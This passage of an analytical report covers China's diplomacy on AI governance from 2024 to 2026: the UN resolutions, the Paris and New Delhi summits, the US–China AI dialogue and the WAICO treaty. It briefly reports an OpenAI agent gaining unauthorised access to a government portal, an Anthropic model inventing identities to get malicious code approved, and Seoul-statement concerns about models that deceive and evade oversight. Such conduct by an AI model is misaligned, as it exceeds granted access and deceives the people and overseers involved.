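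China's own resolution followed on 1 July, also without a vote. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) puts the number of co-sponsors, which included the United States, at 143. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military uses of AI. The table compares the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), with the Chinese one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024).

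| Subject | American-led resolution, March | Chinese-led resolution, July |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe AI in the service of development, with advice on national regulation | Help for developing countries to build skills, infrastructure and policies |
| Harms it lists | Discrimination, lost privacy, unreliable information, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges" |
| Safeguards | Testing before release, reporting of flaws and incidents, labels for AI-made content, human oversight | Measures against bias; attention to the risks of open-source AI |
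| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States should respect human rights when they build and use AI |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Role of the UN | Helping countries reach a consensus on AI | Central coordination of development cooperation |

The American text is more detailed on safety, while the Chinese text is more detailed on assistance, including joint laboratories, training centres, seminars and a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties poorer countries face. But the two texts overlap. The first thing the Assembly resolved in the American text in March, before any mention of safety, was to close the gap in AI between and within countries, and the Chinese drafters repeated the phrase in July.

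The Chinese resolution's sentence about danger also borrows from the American one. It begins almost word for word the same way, with the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI. The American version then gives a long list of harms, from entrenched inequality to compound threats, while the Chinese version ends with a vague phrase about potential risks. UN drafters often reuse language that members have already accepted, because nobody needs to negotiate it again, so the borrowing is less interesting than the omission of a list everyone had agreed to three months earlier. China or its developing-country partners may have wanted a resolution that focused on opportunity.

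China's resolution used stronger language about risk than the Initiative on one point, open-source AI. The Initiative had promoted it without mentioning risks, but the resolution notes the potential risks of open models as well as their benefits. China also accepted several references to human rights, a term that does not appear in the Initiative.

China gave up most of its political programme to reach consensus. The resolution does not mention exclusive groups or coercive measures, and it proposes no new AI institution. China had claimed equal rights to AI for every country, but the members agreed on equal opportunities, "while respecting intellectual property rights". The phrase "mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology may refuse to hand it over. All that remains of China's complaint about chips is a line expressing concern about actions "inconsistent with international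 law" that could hinder AI. China often describes American sanctions that way, but the United States could accept the line, believing its own controls were lawful.

The Chinese resolution gave Chinese diplomats one phrase they could use, a call on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, cited it within hours. The US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips ten days earlier, and Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The same phrase had appeared in the American resolution, in a paragraph about companies and competition. China put it in a separate paragraph and addressed it to the whole international community.

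Neither government published its reasons for backing the other's resolution, but the texts suggest why doing so was easy. The Chinese resolution promised poorer countries help that Washington had already endorsed, and it created no body that China might control. Opposing it would have meant voting against assistance to most of the Assembly's members. The American resolution left each state free to regulate according to its own "priorities and circumstances" and accepted the UN as a place to discuss AI, which Beijing had wanted for a year. Fu called the two texts complementary and thanked the Americans for their "positive role" at the same press conference where he demanded an end to the investment limits.

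China's resolution had slightly more sponsors than the American one, 143 to 123, but countries gave up nothing by sponsoring, and many sponsored both. For these governments the resolutions were separate offers, and they had no reason to refuse either. Zambia, an original sponsor of the American draft, became China's closest partner in the next stage of its campaign.

### From Shanghai to the Group of Friends

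Three days after the vote, Chinese premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and forum that now included a high-level meeting on governance. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the three suggestions he made to an audience of about 1,000. He called first for innovation, with "free trade in equipment" and stable supply chains, then help for developing countries, and finally governance that would keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for an international mechanism open to every country.

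The conference issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* the same day. The text, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024), uses "we" but lists no signatories, so it is hard to know who "we" are. Foreign guests included the president of Brazil's supreme court and the heads of the UN's industrial development agency and the BRICS countries' development bank. None could commit a government to a policy on AI. The Bletchley Declaration has weaknesses, but 28 countries endorsed it.

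Much of the Shanghai declaration restates the Initiative, including the call for tests graded by risk. The participants also supported the UN as the "main channel" for governance. The section on safety begins with "data security and privacy protection", a different focus from that of the Bletchley process, and then covers hacking, disinformation and terrorism. The declaration does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm.

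In September China moved from stating principles to offering help with AI capacity building. Early in the month, its government and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop on the subject in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries. On 25 September Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia. Serbia's president and an Indonesian minister also attended. Three days earlier, UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that includes partnerships for AI capacity building. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), a commentary by Yi Zeng, presents China's plan as the first concrete contribution to that part of the compact.

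The plan has five goals and ten Chinese actions. *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), a sceptical blog post, reproduces the English text. China said it was "ready" to build infrastructure and laboratories with other countries, work with them on AI models for farming and health care, help develop language data, and open a platform for cooperation. The only item with a number and a deadline was a promise of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. The plan contains no budget, and it includes computing power, which many of these countries lack most, under the general heading of infrastructure. This was a small beginning compared with China's Global Development Initiative, which had a fund of several billion dollars.

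The blog describes the plan as an attempt to put China at the centre of an international system run through the UN, and notes that it covers cooperation between North and South and within the South, but not among rich countries. This reading is a little strained, since a plan to help developing countries has no obvious reason to cover cooperation among rich ones. But the blog is right that China would lead, since nearly every action in the plan begins with what China is ready to do.

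Wang's speech was more pointed than the plan. He argued that AI governance includes ethics, standards and capacity building as well as safety, and that a "biased or selective approach" would not work. He did not name the summits, but the description fits them well, since their organisers had chosen to concentrate on the gravest risks from frontier models and to hold the most useful meetings without China. He also warned against making AI "a tool for maintaining hegemony", which Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) put in its headline.

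Wang ended by proposing a Group of Friends, an informal caucus like the one China had set up for the Global Development Initiative in 2022. China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* includes the United States, Britain and France among them. Diplomats attend many such launches to gather information, so the turnout reflects interest more than support.

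The choice of Zambia as partner gave the group an African co-chair and made it harder to dismiss as a Chinese project. Its Chinese origins are still clear, because Fu cited Xi's Initiative as the foundation of the group's work, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. China took fourteen months to get from announcing the Initiative to forming the group, compared with four for its development initiative, and the AI effort had to go through a UN resolution first. The delay may have been worthwhile, since the group could now claim to carry out the wishes of the General Assembly.

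### Risk language before different audiences

The strategic reading predicts that Chinese officials talked less about danger when addressing developing countries. The 2024 texts allow a fairly direct check of this. The table includes two texts that China did not write, for comparison.

| Text or speech | Main audience | Human control | Dangers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March | All UN members | Human oversight | Discrimination, lost privacy, accidents, malicious actors |
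| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May (China did not sign) | Summit governments | Models that evade oversight | Chemical and biological weapons, deception, self-copying |
| Chinese-led resolution, July | All UN members | Not mentioned | "Potential risks and challenges" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July | Conference guests from many countries | "Human decision-making and supervision" | Terrorism, hacking, disinformation |
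| Wang's speech, September | Mainly developing countries | AI "always under human control" | Misuse, ethical dilemmas, security risks |
| Action plan, September | Mainly developing countries | "Controllability", in a heading | Bias; otherwise unspecified |
| Fu's speech, December | More than 80 countries, mostly developing | AI "must always be under human control" | Conflicting rules, social risks, ethical challenges |

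Wang and Fu both repeated China's demand for human control of AI to diplomats from poorer countries, though doing so could not win China a seat at Western-led talks. Fu added that AI could develop well only with "robust security guardrails". But China's UN texts and speeches of 2024 contain no warnings as urgent as those of July 2023, when its ambassador asked the Security Council for a pause button and compared AI to a runaway horse. None of the 2024 material describes a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe.

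Anyone who treats this as evidence of insincerity also has to explain the first row. The United States co-wrote the Seoul statement on biological weapons and machines that deceive their operators, but mentioned neither danger in its own resolution. American diplomats also adapted to the Assembly, where most members wanted to hear about schools, hospitals and the gap in computing power. A text that needs everyone's consent also tends to lose its sharpest phrases. Some of the softening in China's language must come from the same pressures.

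China said little about safety even where it was free to choose its words. Wang left catastrophic misuse out of his speech, and the action plan, which China wrote alone, puts safety last among both its five goals and its ten actions. The content of the safety goal is stronger than its placement suggests. China supported a common system for assessing AI risk "under the framework of the U.N." and proposed that countries carry out assessments jointly. In his commentary, Zeng called safety and governance vital components of capacity building, arguing that a country needs them to develop and use AI well, but he did not repeat his warning about extinction.

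The pattern best fits the separate-tracks reading. When addressing developing countries, Chinese officials still mentioned risk but did not press it, repeating the language about human control that their government had used since 2022. In New York, they did not raise the idea they had endorsed at Bletchley, that the most capable general-purpose models carry special and possibly catastrophic dangers.

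## The summits in Paris and New Delhi and the retreat from the Bletchley agenda, 2025–2026

Ministers in Seoul had hoped that the next summit would receive proposals for deciding when an AI model's risks become severe. France, the host, planned a much broader programme. It called the event the AI Action Summit, asked India to co-chair it, and chose five themes: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Participants from more than 100 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

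The joint statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities, starting with wider access to AI. Founding members launched a platform to support "Public Interest AI" with data, computing power, money and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of other observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

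China signed the Paris statement, along with 57 other states, the European Union and the African Union's commission. It had sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was much more senior than its representative at Bletchley. Much of the text suited Beijing. It favoured open models and help for developing countries, and the signatories renewed their commitment to two planned UN bodies on AI. They also listed China's World AI Conference, due in Shanghai that July, among the next milestones. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, nevertheless described the statement as building on the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

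But China's gains in Paris were modest. The signatories acknowledged the UN's resolutions, the African Union's strategy and the G7's Hiroshima process, but not the Initiative, which the British summary of the Bletchley summit had mentioned. They did not criticise technology barriers either. Many other governments already held the Chinese positions that reached the final text.

### Two refusals

The United States and Britain did not sign. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). BusinessCloud reported that he wanted growth to take priority over safety. Vance also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, by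 which he clearly meant China.

The American objection to the statement is less clear. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported that Washington had raised concerns about the wording, reportedly including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". This is plausible, because the Trump administration had just begun to leave the Paris climate agreement and close federal diversity programmes. The objection is very unlikely to have been about severe risk, which the statement barely mentioned.

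Britain gave the opposite kind of reason for not signing. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Baroness Twycross, a junior minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the Americans. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

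Opinions differed on whether to believe the British government's explanation for not signing the Paris statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised the decision outright. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, was kinder, suggesting that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

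Britain's decision in New Delhi a year later counts against the kinder interpretation. Both Britain and the United States endorsed a declaration there that contained even less on global governance and only a short passage on security. Britain may have had its own reasons on both occasions, but its stated objection to the Paris text applies at least as well to the New Delhi one.

### New Delhi

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, and its first section after the preamble is about "democratizing AI resources", or making the technology cheaper and easier to obtain.

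The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), available in full on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, mentions several projects. A charter is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, and a platform called the "Global AI Impact Commons" is meant to help countries copy each other's successful uses of AI. Another platform, the "Trusted AI Commons", collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The participants only "take note" of most of these projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without accepting any obligation. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text. Daily Sabah, in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

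The section on security is two paragraphs long. Participants recognised the importance of secure AI, voluntary measures led by industry and policies "that enable innovation". They also considered it important to better understand "potential security aspects", but did not say what these were. This wording was settled before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, already contains the section in its final form. The draft does not record which governments shaped the language.

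By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. China, the United States, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, which suggests that the text required little of its signatories. Of the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

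A word count of the three declarations, excluding titles and lists of signatories, shows how much their subject changed. The first column uses the UK government's text.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst harm described | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Harm to "information integrity" | None |
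| Testing of AI models | A strong responsibility of frontier developers | "Audit", as one part of a public-interest project | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks |
| Access to AI | Support for capacity building | First of six priorities | First section after the preamble |
| United Nations | Its development goals | Its development goals, its resolutions and two planned bodies on AI | Not mentioned |
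| Sovereignty | Not mentioned | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "Respecting national sovereignty" |

Counting words is a crude method, and the Bletchley text is somewhat longer than the other two. One precise sentence about biological weapons would also matter more than a dozen vague mentions of risk, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text contains one.

China signed the general warning at Bletchley, did not sign the more detailed one in Seoul, and then signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which barely addressed severe risks. A government worried mainly about catastrophic risk would have found the Seoul text the most attractive of the four. The pattern fits better with a government that wanted access to technology, respect for sovereignty and to be seen taking part. But it is weak evidence about China in particular, because most of the Seoul signatories also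 accepted the later texts without publicly objecting that severe risks had been largely dropped.

### The safety institutes change their names

The testing bodies that grew out of Bletchley continued after the summits' focus changed. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. British officials had already left bias to other bodies when they planned the Bletchley summit, so the institute's work changed less than the new name suggested.

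The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still made voluntary testing agreements with companies and looked for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. But Lutnick also wanted it to assess AI from America's adversaries, including any back doors, and to resist foreign rules that he considered a burden on American companies. That autumn the center evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they were less capable than leading American models and much easier for an attacker to hijack when they worked as agents.

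The network linking the institutes also dropped the word "safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the members' existing work of comparing test methods so that a result from one country would be meaningful in another. China was still not a member. The Chinese experts who had been building a counterpart since Bletchley had presented it at a side event in Paris, but an American center with orders to look for faults in Chinese models would not be an easy partner for them.

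Governments kept up the technical work of the Bletchley process while their leaders stopped talking about its purpose. RUSI noticed the same split in Paris, where momentum waned at the main event while researchers at side events reported progress on managing AI's risks. It was also encouraged by the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. Testing can continue for a while without a summit declaration, but a new minister can more easily cut or redirect an institute that no international commitment mentions.

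### Trump and Xi take up the subject

As severe risk disappeared from the summits, it slowly returned in talks between the United States and China. The two governments held no official AI dialogue in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October that year, and the Chinese account listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation. They also discussed supporting each other's 2026 summits, the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and the G20 in the United States, according to Caixin Global's *China sees stable period for US ties after Xi-Trump summit* (2025). These summits gave the leaders two more occasions to talk.

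The first agreement came in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had decided to start talks on AI between their governments. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced this first.

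AI had not been prominent at the Beijing meeting. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that technology issues were only "lightly" discussed and that neither government's account mentioned the growing competition over technology. But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the start of institution-building a profound, little-noticed achievement. By then Washington had eased some chip controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, although it still withheld the best chips.

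Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it was afraid of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. They expected more restrictions whatever the talks produced.

The two governments first held the dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry, does not report what the officials discussed. Placing AI under the trade talks was practical because those negotiators already met regularly, whereas the Biden administration's separate dialogue had ended after one meeting. But it also meant that either government could treat AI safety as something to trade for concessions on tariffs or chips.

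By then the politics of AI risk had become heated. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that this would require cooperation with China, although he wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

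At first, Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help America. Beijing's response is some evidence against the view that its concern about AI is sincere, because a government that shared Amodei's worry could have agreed about the danger while rejecting his hostility towards China. This evidence is not conclusive, since his proposal would have slowed Chinese companies as well as American ones, and leaders often dismiss an idea in public while considering it in private.

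Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments formally established the dialogue, arranged another exchange for November, and agreed on a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term. However, the Chinese government's text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

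The incident channel could be the most demanding AI safety measure China had accepted. To use it, a government would have to tell its main rival about a serious and possibly embarrassing failure, without being sure that the rival would keep the information private or share its own failures in return. None of the summit declarations required that. How demanding the channel is depends largely on what counts as an incident, which neither government defined in its announcement. Trump had not become a supporter of regulation, either. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

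Bessent set out American hopes for the talks in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology. The Bletchley testing agreement had gone ahead without China three years earlier. Washington was now proposing to discuss testing with Beijing, with neither Britain nor any other ally taking part.

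On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi was still prepared to discuss governing AI with Washington. According to the Chinese state report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), he told Trump that their countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

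Bessent told an American television channel on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's account. The Chinese report says Xi spoke of human control over AI in general and mentions no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that an American lead was the best defence against them.

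The two presidents were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These talks are the best evidence since Bletchley that China's concern about AI risks is sincere. Xi had little to gain from raising human control with Trump, who disliked the subject, and there were no developing countries in the room to impress. But China could also have had a strategic motive, because bilateral talks give it the equal standing that the summits never did, and it does not have to share the credit. The Lima statement had already fitted this pattern. If the incident channel is ever used, that will be better evidence of China's motives than anything the leaders have said.

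### Who leads the summits now

As a bid for Western leadership, the summit series was much weaker by 2026 than it had been in 2023. The subject Britain had chosen for Bletchley was gone from the New Delhi text. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration and signed the New Delhi one only when it contained no obligations. In Shenzhen, Trump said he was against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His opposition made it difficult for Britain to lead other countries towards such rules, because the United States is its strongest ally.

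The number of supporting countries did grow, from 28 to almost 90, which some people regard as the series' real success. Optimism like that of *The Batch* is easy to find. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), for example, welcomed a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

*The Batch* is the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an American company that teaches people to build AI, and its readers mostly want to use the technology, but the argument does not depend on enthusiasm for AI. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and were never going to join the testing agreement. Their governments have to find computing power, electricity and trained staff, and a summit that did not address these needs would have had little claim to be global. Broad attendance may also help officials know whom to call in a crisis.

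The summits arguably lost their purpose by turning to development and access, which other organisations already dealt with. The UN had passed two resolutions on them in 2024. No other meeting of governments brought the United States and China together with the leading companies to discuss severe risks from frontier models, and the summits stopped doing this just as the models became more capable. The hazards were also becoming less theoretical. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

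The evidence so far favors the second case. The Seoul ministers had covered both severe risk and the wider agenda in one statement, so widening the summits did not require dropping severe risk. The New Delhi summit gave poorer countries little in return for the change, because its charter and platforms included no binding promises of money or computing power.

The change also made the two projects more alike. The New Delhi participants endorsed wider access, open-source AI and respect for sovereignty, all of which China had put in the Initiative. China could comfortably sign such a text, but India, as host, was now competing for the audience China had been trying to win over. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes India as presenting itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China.

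Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Many of the UN agencies through which China prefers to work are based there.

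## China's proposed organization and the new UN bodies, 2025–2026

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a new international body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

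The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, counted more than 1,500 attendees from 73 countries and regions. They included a UN under-secretary-general and ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries. In the 2023 Initiative, China had supported discussions at the UN about an AI institution. It was now proposing its own, with a name and a probable seat in Shanghai but no published charter.

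### The Action Plan

The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a thirteen-point road map. The table compares the Initiative with the plan's full text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Subject | The Initiative, 2023 | The Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A separate clause, with duties for foreign suppliers | One of the guiding principles |
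| Safety | Tests graded by risk, traceable systems, human control | Graded tests and traceability again, plus shared information on threats and emergency response |
| Open source | One phrase | Cross-border developer communities, with safety guidelines for them |
| Technology barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | A request to lower technical barriers |
| Developing countries | A stronger voice and unspecified help | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data sets |
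| United Nations | Discussions on a new institution | Support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| Technical standards | Broad agreement on standards | Work through the existing international standards bodies |
| Electricity, data supply, use of AI by industry and government | Little or nothing | Separate points on each |

Most of the new material is about building and using AI. It recommends that governments build data centres and networks, agree on how to measure AI's energy and water use, and introduce AI in public services such as health care and education. Much of this resembles Chinese industrial policy applied worldwide, and many poorer countries were also asking for it.

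The Action Plan is less confrontational than the Initiative. China dropped its criticism of coercive measures, as it had in its UN resolution a year earlier, and left out the Initiative's request for restraint with military AI. China hopes to recruit members for a new organization, so it has good reason to avoid making them take sides against Washington.

Safety is tenth of the thirteen points, but China went further on it than in 2023. It asked countries to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, which partly restored the early-warning idea that the Initiative had left out. This made its language on risk somewhat more practical, which is unexpected on the strategic reading. The language was no more alarming than before, as China again described no particular catastrophe.

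### From proposal to treaty

China took almost a year to turn Li's proposal into an agreement. On 17 June 2026, officials told a government press conference that China was speeding up the work. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, presented this as a step to "practice multilateralism". On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China.

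The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai.

Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, some through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to the Fudan centre's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were officially 38 founding members, mostly developing countries, with Russia, Belarus and Serbia among the exceptions.

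China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. Xinhua quotes him as promising to keep working towards putting the organization into operation, so WAICO was not yet operating nearly four months after the ceremony. Ratification is a better measure of support than the number of signatories, because a government usually signs a treaty of this kind to show that it intends to join and accepts the obligations only when it ratifies.

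SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the agreement. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and other organizations as observers and set up working groups. In early August the members had not yet decided who would lead WAICO. Veronika Blablová, of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Slovakia, wrote in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would function. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO will have hundreds of staff or a small office that depends on Chinese government money.

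SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work:

1. Capacity building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
2. Matching countries that want AI with suppliers, including by building open-source projects together.
3. Helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect a company, block the release of a model or penalise a member. They also differ from the plan Ma described in 2025, which put drafting guidelines first. Blablová thinks many observers are wrong to treat WAICO as a rule-making body, because governance and standards are only one part of its work. China may have found that governments were more interested in training and technology than in rules, or it may have postponed the harder task of negotiating rules until the organization has staff.

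At the 2025 conference, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported a different kind of body, an international consortium to deal with emerging risks. The founding agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but no priority on SESEC's list is specifically about severe risks from the most capable models.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, called WAICO the first organization of its kind in the world in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is fair if it means an organization founded by treaty solely to deal with AI. But governments had already worked together on AI for years in the Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC names as WAICO's counterpart among richer countries.

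SESEC also repeats a Chinese research centre's estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. The International Renewable Energy Agency is a more useful comparison, since it had 75 signatories on its first day and WAICO had 29.

### Xi in Shanghai

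Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the signing. Li had opened the previous two. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. The same report counts representatives of 102 countries and international organizations. The conference documents included two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics, and a chair's statement, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* reproduces. Diplomats often use that form when the host wants to record a discussion without asking every participant to agree to the wording.

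Xi's offers were more specific than those in China's 2024 capacity-building plan. China outlined about 5,000 training places, which it would provide through cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It would also provide an AI system for weather warnings. The training places are a useful contribution, but China had reported four times as many in about a year under its Global Development Initiative.

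Chinese companies may have been as persuasive as Xi. Just before the conference, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large language model anyone can download and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it was in the top three of one ranking of models and much cheaper than its leading American rivals. The paper argued that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without such products. A government that already runs its services on a Chinese model has a practical reason to join an organization where China will discuss standards.

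This advantage could disappear. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If Beijing restricted downloads, it would be doing something close to what it accuses Washington of doing to China. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese developers may struggle to pay for the technology on which Beijing's diplomacy depends, because companies that give their models away cannot charge much for them.

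Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen security. Chatham House includes human control among the features of China's vision, but adds that this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. That is a fair warning about censorship, but it does not make the concern about AI insincere. The Party values control more than most governments do, and it too would lose control of a system that escaped its operators.

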